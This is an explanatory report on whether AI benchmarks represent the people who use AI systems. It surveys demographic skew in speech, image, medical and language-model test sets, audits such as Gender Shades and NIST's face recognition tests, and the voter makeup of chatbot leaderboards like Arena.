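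The parliamentary set does not mirror any population. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments had many women and because typical skin colour there lies towards the two ends of the scale. The members face the camera in good light, so a high score on their portraits may not carry over to blurred or badly lit pictures. Casual Conversations, a later dataset, has videos of paid participants. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) cites it as an example of deliberate sampling by group, and notes that its second version considers the choice of groups in more depth.

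Early speech tests were even more lopsided. TIMIT, first released in 1988, contains recordings of 630 native speakers of American English, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, 70% of the speakers were male, 91.7% were White and 4.1% were Black. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents but left those recordings off the published disc.

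VoxCeleb 1, released in 2017, tests whether software can tell if two recordings come from the same person. It holds 153,516 clips of 1,251 celebrities, taken from YouTube. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, used the dataset's records to count speakers and recordings. They found that 45% of the speakers were female, and that 63.9% were American, 17.2% British and 4.3% Canadian. One version of the test uses only the 40 speakers whose names begin with E. Women are 38% of those speakers but supply 29.5% of the recordings, so counting only speakers understates the gender imbalance in this version.

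VoxCeleb's list of celebrities came from a face dataset, and face recognition software confirmed who was speaking in each video, so people whose faces the software failed to recognise were left out of the test. The makeup of the test also can't be inferred from the training data. Americans make up 29% of the speakers in VoxCeleb 2, which developers use to train models for the same contest, and more than twice that share of the speakers in the test.

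### Photographs and medical cases

The makers of ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled photographs, searched the web and the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures to match thousands of nouns, then paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check the matches. The pictures did not necessarily come from the same countries as the workers. Bergman and colleagues cite studies that traced the pictures in large object-recognition datasets overwhelmingly to wealthier Western countries. They describe Dollar Street, which shows household objects from homes in many countries and at many income levels, as an improvement.

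ImageNet's subjects are skewed as well. Most researchers use the 1,000-category version from a 2012 contest. *Datasets* counts 118 dog breeds among those categories but only three kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted the countries named in the captions and related text of five more recent image collections, which developers use mainly for training. The United States was named most often in four of them and Iceland in the fifth. Countries with a larger share of world GDP tended to have a larger share of the mentions, with an average correlation of 0.78. The method searches for the names of countries, nationalities and cities, so it misses pictures whose text includes none of these. Iceland's lead may reflect what people like to photograph more than where people live.

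*InclusionMed* (2026) collected 388 candidate medical benchmarks. It sorts benchmarks by whose needs or work the tasks involve (patients and the public, health professionals, or administrators) and by whether the tasks mainly require knowledge, reasoning or action, which gives nine combinations. Only four public benchmarks passed its checks on quality, access and whether they still separated strong models from weak ones. The final set adds one private benchmark and covers three of the nine combinations, and none of its five benchmarks falls under patients and the public.

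One of the five benchmarks consists of 75 cases from US healthcare administration, and another of 312 diagnostic cases, all from the published records of Massachusetts General Hospital. Each benchmark contributes 20% of the overall score, although the smallest has 22 cases and the largest 525, so a single case in the smallest counts as much as about 24 in the largest. These figures count tasks rather than patients, so they don't show whether the cases match the age, sex or ethnicity of the people a hospital treats.

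### Questions for language models

For *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025), Kraft, Simon and Schimmler chose 30 benchmarks that were often cited or often appeared in reports on leading models. They matched the people, places and events in the questions from 20 of these benchmarks to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records facts such as a person's sex, occupation and religion.

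All the benchmarks built on Wikipedia had far more men than women. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the named locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA, the shares were 31% and 15%. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data to compare. CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday life and isn't built on Wikipedia, had 179 questions with words such as "he" or "man" and 49 with words such as "she" or "woman".

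Kraft and colleagues also read the papers that introduced the 30 benchmarks. None gave better social representation as a reason for creating the benchmark, and most gave no details of the people who wrote or labelled the questions. All but one of the benchmarks were entirely in English, though only 12 of the papers mentioned the language.

A test can also favour American users without mentioning America. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between the United States and elsewhere. American forms were the majority in all 11, from 62.4% of the matches in MedQA, a medical exam test, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA figure is less striking because only 7.6% of its questions contained any such form.

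A scoring rule can mark a correct answer wrong because it follows a different convention. Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, using another valid spelling, date format or time format. Under DROP's official exact-match rule, the score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 36 to 92 points for the loss, and it applies only to answers that can be written in more than one way.

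Newer benchmarks can also have odd gaps. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in October 2024. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) checked every question and found that 362 (8.4%) concerned the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But 128 of those were about Colombia, and 117 of the 128 asked when a Colombian town was founded. They traced the 117 to a single contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South's share is 5.4%. Counting questions by country alone would make SimpleQA's coverage of Colombia look unusually good.

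### Languages, regions and translated tests

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. A language model extracted the details from each benchmark's paper, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, while the languages of Oceania and South America hardly appear. The ten languages with the most digital resources typically have tests for 14 of 15 kinds of task. The 160 languages with the fewest resources usually have tests for only one to three kinds, often translation or the classification of short texts, and have almost no safety tests.

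*AtlasNLP* (2026) lists 1,245 languages in datasets for language research, but warns that a language label does not establish which country a dataset represents. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) instead looks at pairs of language and region, such as Bosnian in Bosnia, and compares the web text available for each pair with 277 benchmarks of cultural knowledge. It finds no region-specific benchmark for 863 of the pairs (14.8%). British English has the most web text of any pair, but no benchmark covers it on 8 of the 14 cultural topics.

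Many of the languages in these counts appear because someone translated an English test. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language version of a dataset separately and found that 56% were translations from English, 36% were original to the language and 8% were partly adapted. Europe and East Asia depend most on translation. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material because researchers there have built datasets from scratch.

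Translating a benchmark doesn't change what its questions are about. *Global MMLU* (2024) reports that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used English test of school and professional subjects, require cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the regions tagged in those questions, 64.5% were North America and 20.4% Europe, and 86.5% of the cultures tagged were Western. If a team translates a question about the powers of the US Senate into Swahili, the benchmark covers one more language, but the question still tests American civics. A model that learned the answer from English text may get it right while knowing little about Kenyan law, and its Swahili score would then overstate how well it serves users in Kenya. A clumsy translation could instead make the model look worse than it is.

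Tests written in the language itself avoid these problems, but they can be shallow, for instance if they consist of Wikipedia trivia, and they tend to cover few languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual test at all. Developers almost never used original-language benchmarks such as AfroBench, for African languages, or MILU, for Indian ones.

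### From a skewed count to a wrong score

A skewed count shows that a benchmark score may be distorted, but not by how much. Calculating that with the weighted-mean formula also requires the group's share of the use population and the model's score on each group.

A count also doesn't show whether an unrepresentative benchmark makes a model look better or worse than it is. Models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, but *Datasets* describes an exception in Adult, a set of US census records from 1994 that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A standard model is more accurate for Black people and for women than overall, because almost all of them in the data earned less than $50,000 and so were easy to classify. A test with too few Black people and women would make the model look less accurate than it is.

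The population that uses a system is often unknown too. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. English was the language of 76.3% of the prompts and of an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users. But internet users are only a stand-in for chatbot users, whose mix of languages may be different.

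### What "representative" can mean

Calling a share too low requires some idea of what it should be. Bergman and colleagues compare several answers, using a hypothetical system that must detect hate speech in Portuguese wherever people speak the language.

Evaluators usually match a benchmark's proportions to those of a population. A random sample of Portuguese posts would be mostly Brazilian, so evaluators would learn little from it about how the system performs in Angola or Mozambique. They could instead decide which communities matter and collect enough posts from each. Every community would then have a usable sample size, but some samples might be less varied than others. The posts from Mozambique, for example, might be near-duplicates of one another.

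Benchmark designers can also start from the domain, meaning the range of cases the system must handle, and sample every important form of hate speech, but this too can leave people out. CheckList, which tests language software on a carefully chosen range of sentences, was designed only for English, and Bergman and colleagues point out that its paper never states this.

Bergman and colleagues recommend combining the last two approaches, so that the test covers the variety of cases within each group. The word *bicha* means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil, so the test has to include both uses. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, even though Portugal's population is much smaller. Such a test is good at finding failures, but its average score would be a poor estimate of accuracy in use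 unless the evaluator reweighted the results.

A benchmark sometimes needs to represent people other than the system's users. Radiologists use software that reads X-rays, for example, but the test has to represent the patients. Even when a benchmark should represent users, current users may not be the right group to sample. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, observe that companies train speech recognition on recordings that represent their customers, who may not represent the public. People whose speech the software recognizes poorly have less reason to become customers, so a sample of current users could underrepresent them.

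Bergman and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from the 2022 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Four papers claimed that their data were representative and eight that they were diverse, but only three explicitly considered groups of people when building the dataset. A 2026 audit by Nayeem and Rafiei found that all 16 resources it covered documented where their content came from, but none specified whose needs the scores were supposed to reflect. Bergman and colleagues argue that a representative test of a general-purpose model may be impossible, because nobody can list all the people and uses it would have to cover.

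### Missing records, privacy and disputed categories

Evaluators may be unable to find the groups they want in the data. Buolamwini and Gebru give the example of software that detects skin cancer. Nobody can measure how well it works on darker skin unless the images come with a record of skin colour. Some communities leave few digital traces because they have little internet access. Labelling enough people in every combination of groups is also expensive.

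Collecting the missing records can put people at risk. Netflix published about 100 million film ratings for a contest that began in 2006, replacing customers' names with numbers. Two researchers identified some customers by comparing the ratings with public ones on IMDb. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix cancelled a second contest. Bergman and colleagues add that better representation usually means more surveillance, and some communities may reasonably prefer to stay out of a dataset, especially one for face recognition. Paying willing participants, as the makers of Casual Conversations did, addresses consent but limits how many people a test can include.

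The categories are open to dispute. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can have very different skin. But the Fitzpatrick scale they used is uneven, since three of its six types apply to people usually seen as White. They also sorted people into male and female by name, title and appearance, which leaves out transgender people and anyone who is neither.

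The VoxCeleb figures also rely on guesses, because the dataset's makers took each speaker's citizenship from Wikipedia and used it as a sign of accent. India alone has seven languages with more than 50 million native speakers each, so a test with plenty of "Indian" speakers could still miss most of the accents a voice system would have to handle there.

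## Tests that score each group separately

Counting the people from each group in a benchmark shows whose results the average could hide, but not whether the system does worse on them. To find that out, an evaluator has to score each group separately. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the idea is simple but every step involves a choice, and these choices can create a gap between groups, hide one or change its apparent size.

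### From groups to scores

The evaluator first chooses the groups. Race and gender are obvious candidates because a faulty system may add to disadvantages that people already face, but someone has to decide who belongs to which category. Asking the people themselves is best, since evaluators who guess from photographs make mistakes and assign labels that people may reject. Grouping by traits such as skin tone or hair length avoids some of these problems, but the evaluator still has to choose cut-offs, and results for people with short hair are weak evidence about gender. Barocas and colleagues recommend scoring combinations of traits as well as single ones, because a system can do fairly well on women and on dark-skinned people while failing dark-skinned women.

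The test cases can come from four places.

| Source of test cases | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often holds too few people from small groups and no record of who belongs to them |
| Material copied from the web | Evaluators can pick sources that supply enough of each group | The people shown have rarely agreed to it |
| Records of the system's own use | The cases match those the system meets | Small groups stay small |
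| People recruited for the test | Evaluators can ask about group membership and control the conditions | Slow and expensive, and it puts a burden on groups that are already disadvantaged |

The groups usually differ in other ways that affect the score. When NIST tested face recognition in 2019, the software more often failed to match two photographs of the same person for Asian people than for Black or white people. But the time between the two photographs also differed between the groups, and this may have caused the gap.

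An evaluator can leave conditions such as lighting and glasses as they occur in use, which keeps the test realistic but makes a gap between groups hard to explain. Holding conditions constant, for example by using only well-lit pictures, makes the groups easier to compare but can hide a gap. Poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin, and a test in good light would miss this. The most conclusive method is to test every combination of group and condition, but the number of pictures needed grows quickly. Two sexes, two skin types, two kinds of lighting and the presence or absence of glasses already make 16 combinations, each of which needs enough pictures for a dependable score.

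The evaluator then chooses a metric and scores each group. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of one group and 10% of another, the gap is nine percentage points, but members of the second group are ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected. The ratio makes the harm easier to see. Each score also needs a margin of error, calculated without treating ten recordings of one speaker as ten independent cases. For small groups, an evaluator may have to choose between a noisy raw score and a steadier estimate that also uses data from other groups. Kawano and colleagues offer a form of cross-validation, which checks estimates against held-back data, to help with that choice.

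Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory tests, used to look for gaps worth investigating, from confirmatory tests, in which evaluators state a hypothesis in advance and account for every factor that could affect the result. They consider most of the well-known tests exploratory.

### Gender Shades

The best-known of these tests is the Gender Shades audit. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guessed whether a face was male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used their balanced set of 1,270 parliamentary portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified.

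| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

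Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Scores by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated their error rate. The Face++ software, for example, did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so a single score for darker-skinned people would hide that nearly all the errors in that group were on women.

These rates also show how much an older benchmark could have understated the software's errors. If each company's error rates by group had been the same on IJB-A, where only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, the overall error would have been about 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM, less than half of each company's error on the balanced set. The companies would have ranked in the same order, so a buyer would still have picked the best product but would have thought it much more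 accurate than it was for darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru appear to have swapped the names of two metrics, but their error rates are sound. They call their metric positive predictive value, which for women would mean the share of "female" labels that were correct. Their numbers fit together only if it means the share of women who were labelled correctly, which is the true positive rate. In the South African portraits, IBM's software mislabelled one of 64 lighter-skinned men and none of 27 lighter-skinned women. The paper gives those men an error rate of 1.6%, which is one in 64. It lists 96.4% as the true positive rate, but that is the share of "female" labels that were correct (27 of 28).

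### Photo quality, small groups and thresholds

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. About 86% of the African members had darker skin, compared with only 3% of the European members, so comparing skin types largely meant comparing African and European photographs. Differences in photo quality could therefore have affected the results.

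Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately. Its parliament had both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members, and its portraits were sharp and evenly lit. Microsoft's software still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, IBM's 33.1% and Face++'s 36.0%. None of the three misclassified more than 5.7% of any other group. So differences in photographs between parliaments can't explain most of the gap.

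Cameras could still have contributed, because default settings often suit lighter skin and would affect darker faces within a single parliament too. This is consistent with Microsoft's software making no mistakes on the 192 darker-skinned South African men, who presumably faced the same cameras. Software that tends to label unclear pictures "male" would get those men right and misclassify the women. With only two possible labels, the balance of errors between women and men depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Moving it would have shifted some errors from women to men, but none of the three companies let customers do so.

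Results for small groups call for more caution. The audit included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% error rate for them is roughly six points either way, far too small to explain the gap. The perfect scores for lighter-skinned women in South Africa are based on only 27 people. Software that misclassified one in ten of these women would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time.

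The audit found a large gap on these portraits but did not establish its cause, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data. They also expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, but did not test any.

### The re-audit

In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies a copy of the paper that did not name them. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

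| Company | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company, but at the three companies in the first audit that rate fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points, and overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men hardly changed, so the companies did not improve one group's results at the expense of another's. The improvement is also relevant to the dispute about photo quality, because the photos were the same in both years. They must have contained enough information for software to classify most of these women correctly.

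Public pressure probably helped, as Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't compare how fast companies improved with and without an audit. The gains may also be partly specific to this test. The original paper described the portrait set well enough for a developer to rebuild it from parliamentary websites and tune software to it, although Raji and Buolamwini say nobody had shared the set itself with the companies.

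IBM's figures show how much a confidence threshold can change a result. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. This rule excludes the hardest faces from the score, and if those faces come disproportionately from one group, it also shrinks the measured gap between groups.

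Raji and Buolamwini left out any picture in which the software failed to find a face. Barocas and colleagues warn against such exclusions in general. If detection fails more often for darker faces, a score based only on detected faces will overstate how well the software works on darker faces.

### Face recognition by region of birth

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which means checking whether two pictures show the same person. The software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false negative) or match pictures of two different people (a false positive). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

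NIST tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit and publishes the results by group. Its results page *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, measures false positives by comparing high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches about 3 in 100,000 pairs overall, then compares the rate across groups.

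Error rates can vary greatly between groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, reports that among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 born in Ghana. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives a rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 at the same threshold.

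The chance of a false match grows when software searches a whole database, because it must correctly reject every person in it. This is NIST's reply to critics who dismissed such rates as too small to matter. At the rates above, comparing a young Ghanaian man's picture with those of 10,000 other young Ghanaian men would produce about six false matches on average. The same search among young Polish men would usually produce none.

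NIST also tests searches directly, because some algorithms do not compare a photograph with every database entry one by one. It searches a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs of some 350,000 people, using about 858,000 better-quality photographs from application offices. The eight groups are defined by two sexes and four regions of birth. In one of NIST's examples, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women.

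Part of that ratio comes from the database, which contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offers more chances of a false match. Dividing by 3.4 leaves a ratio of about 60. The correction can also raise a ratio. An algorithm in NIST's examples produced false matches for West African women 19 times as often as for Eastern European women, but the database holds fewer than half as many West African women, so the ratio for equal numbers would be about 50. NIST therefore warns against applying the search results to other databases. The correction is only approximate, and it fails for algorithms that don't compare pictures one pair at a time.

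A group can therefore be a minority in a database and still account for most of the false matches. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm mistakes one woman for another 100 times as often as it mistakes one man for another. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, about 200 of the searches for women will produce a false match, compared with 8 of the searches for men.

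Overall, NIST finds that the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally make more errors for some groups than for others. False positives differ between groups much more than false negatives do, and are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the very young and the old, with exceptions. In 2019, as Raji and Buolamwini note, NIST found that false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some developers have since reduced these differences. Equal treatment need not reduce accuracy, since NIST (2019) reported that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

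Whether a gap harms anyone depends on how people use the software. At an aircraft gate, almost everyone is in the database, and a traveller the system fails to match can show a paper ticket. At a stadium that checks visitors against a list of banned people, almost no visitors are on the list, so false positives affect innocent people. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects that group, but the system will also miss more people it should have matched.

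One complaint is that NIST's pictures are too good to reflect real use. NIST concedes that it doesn't have every kind of bad picture. But it answers that poor photographs cannot explain the differences in false positives between groups, because these occur even in excellent portraits. It attributes the differences to training that did not cover diverse faces or aim for equal error rates. Bad photography matters more for false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or a tall person has to look down at it. Poor pictures may widen or narrow the gap in false positives, depending on the algorithm. Grother also shows that tiny images of different people, 32 by 24 pixels in one example, can get a high similarity score. A test on clean portraits therefore shows that a gap exists, but not how large it would be on security footage.

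The groups are also approximate. NIST lacks detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. A comparison of people born in Poland and Nigeria may not apply exactly to white and Black residents of London or Chicago.

### Speech, skin and household objects

Evaluators have found similar gaps in other kinds of software. Barocas and colleagues describe a test of six object-recognition systems on pictures of household goods from 50 countries. All six were substantially less accurate on pictures from poorer countries and households. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found skin-lesion classifiers less accurate for Black patients. It also mentions oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Makers tested them mainly on white people,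 and the devices misjudged oxygen levels in people of colour.

In the best-known speech test, Koenecke and colleagues compared speech recognition products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in 2020. They scored each by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. All five did much worse on Black speakers of African American English than on white Californians.

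This test went further than Gender Shades in looking for the cause. A speech recogniser typically has one part that models sounds and one that models which words are likely to follow each other. Outsiders could test only the whole product, but Koenecke and colleagues also compared Black and white people speaking identical sequences of words, which ruled out differences in vocabulary and grammar. The gap remained, so the part that models sounds was probably responsible. Markl and McNulty cite later work showing that grammar matters too. Google's system did badly on the "habitual *be*" of African American English, as in "I be in my office", which means that the speaker is usually there.

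Comparisons between men and women show why speech tests need this kind of control. An older study of broadcast news found that software recognised women's speech more accurately than men's. In those recordings, women were more often newsreaders with a formal style, while men were more often interviewees who hesitated and repeated themselves. The scores for each sex were correct, but much of the gap arose because more of the women were reading from a script. Koenecke and colleagues also found more errors for men, who used more non-standard forms, and the gap in errors between men and women was considerably larger among Black speakers.

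Experimenting with the training data gives better evidence of cause than testing a finished product. Markl and McNulty describe an experiment in which speech recognisers trained on recordings with too few women did significantly better on men. Adding women's voices improved the results for women without making them worse for men. The speakers were reading aloud, so the result may not hold for conversation.

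### Balanced and realistic test sets

Most of these tests deliberately include more people from small groups than a random sample would. Raji and Buolamwini call the parliamentary portraits "user-representative", meaning that they include every kind of user, though not necessarily in the same proportions as the users themselves. The average error rate on such a set therefore doesn't directly measure what users experience. IBM's 12.1% would reflect its customers' experience only if their faces happened to have the same mix of groups as the six parliaments.

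A test set that matches the population the system is used on may have too few people from small groups, but it includes the bad light, odd angles and background noise found in practice. An evaluator who has the resources should use both this kind of set and one with enough people from each group.

Yfantidou and colleagues report that a balanced set can also hide bias. They used data from MyHeart Counts, a US health study in which 4,920 people shared their step counts and other activity data. The study had about one woman for every five men. They trained models to predict each person's next-day step count, which an app could use to set a high or low activity goal. They measured bias by dividing the rate of high goals in a minority group by the rate in the majority, so 1 means equality.

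They then scored the models on a random sample of the data and on an "ideal" test set, selected so that both groups were equally likely to have been highly active. The models consistently appeared less biased on the ideal set. Yfantidou and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that imitates a fair world can hide a model's faults, and that developers should test on data that represent the people they intend to serve.

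"Balanced" here means equal rates of activity, not equal numbers of people, so the result is not an argument against sets like the parliamentary portraits. The result also depends heavily on the metric. Suppose that 60% of people without diabetes and 30% of people with it are highly active. A model that predicted everyone's activity perfectly would give high goals at those rates. It would score 0.5 on the realistic set, which looks like severe bias, and 1 on the ideal set. Testing on the realistic set therefore counts the existing difference in activity as bias, while testing on the ideal set measures only what the model adds to that difference.

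Which of these an evaluator should measure depends on what the app is for. If the goals are meant to encourage people to become more active, giving people with diabetes low goals because they have been less active could hold them back, and the realistic set exposes this. The ideal set is better for checking whether the model underestimates active people who have diabetes. One model in the study gave every user with diabetes a low goal, even the active ones, and would score zero on either set.

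A test can also be unrealistic because its data come from the wrong people. Yfantidou and colleagues point out that older people are the ones who use fall detectors, but the datasets usually consist of young people pretending to fall, since it would be dangerous to ask older people to do it. Scoring men and women separately on such data would not show whether a detector recognizes an 80-year-old's fall.

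Few tests of either kind include the person who acts on the output. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a guard who uses face recognition to let employees into a building. A laboratory test with photographs leaves the guard out, while a trial at the door would measure how often each group gets in. Such trials cost more, and outside researchers often can't run them without the owner's cooperation.

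## Comparisons of human raters from different groups

Many chatbot tests have no answer key, because a task such as writing a wedding speech has no single correct response. Face recognition tests do have one, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Evaluators of chatbots therefore ask people which reply they prefer, or whether a reply is offensive or unsafe, and use those judgments as the score. These raters assess replies for a test, unlike the loan officers and judges who accept or reject advice about a real person. If the raters don't resemble the people who will use the system, the score can be as wrong as one from an unrepresentative set of questions.

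When groups of raters have different preferences, the overall winner can depend on each group's share of the votes. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer model A to model B, but only 45% of older people do. If the under-35s cast 80% of the votes, A gets 57% of the total. If they cast 25%, A gets about 49% and B wins. A leads only when the under-35s cast more than a third of the votes.

### From votes to a ranking

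The best-known public leaderboard of this kind opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same grading standard.

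The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength, *ξ*. The probability that A beats B is

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*ξ*(B) − *ξ*(A))).

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired in a vote. The leaderboard shows these strengths on a scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Model A's 57% would put it about 49 points ahead of B.

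The gaps at the top are much smaller than that. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November 2026 with 1527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. A seven-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. Only two points separated the models in seventh to tenth place, so a small change in who votes could reorder them.

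Arena's rankings allow for chance. In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. They also give more weight to votes on pairs of models that the site rarely shows. Kawano and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to test cases. Here it evens out the pairs of models but doesn't correct for the mix of voters.

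Giving each model a single strength also assumes that one ranking suits everyone. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split LMArena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. With all the votes pooled, their method picked one winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they looked instead for the choice that gave the best result for its worst-served language group, they got a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was the best on average but left some language groups noticeably worse served.

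### Who votes on public leaderboards

Outsiders know little about the people who vote on Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed Arena's public log of about 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024. The log identifies voters only by a scrambled version of their network address and gives no age, sex or country. Of the 1.26 million votes on models that never changed, 22% came from the most active 1% of addresses.

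*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) describes Arena's voters as researchers, engineers and "technically engaged early adopters", but cites no survey of them. The questions they ask are better evidence. Mathematics and coding made up 21% of the English-language contests that Caoui studied, whereas the share of ChatGPT users' conversations about these subjects fell from 12% to 5.1% between 2024 and 2025. Arena may be able to say more about its voters, since LMArena's *Privacy Policy* lists age and country of residence among the data it may collect.

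LMArena tells visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". More votes reduce chance error, but they don't correct an unrepresentative mix of voters.

A lot depends on these votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing only 0.003% of the votes can change the ranking, and cites an experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top places.

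An Arena rank reflects the average preference of self-selected voters on their own prompts. A hospital that wants a chatbot for elderly patients can't assume its patients would vote the same way.

Chen and colleagues found that voters' standards changed a great deal without changing which models won. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, and averaged about 17% over the whole period. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, probably because everyone had got used to better models. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Comparisons seem to be much more stable than judgments of whether a reply is good enough. But the log doesn't record who the voters are, so it can't be used to check whether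 groups such as nurses or pensioners would pick the same winners.

### Chatbot rankings from recruited panels

To compare raters from different groups, researchers have to recruit raters and ask them about themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The participants included about 300 people in the UK and about 300 in the US, and each of these samples roughly matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants chose their own topics but were asked to make some of them controversial or related to personal values. In the opening turn, they saw replies from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

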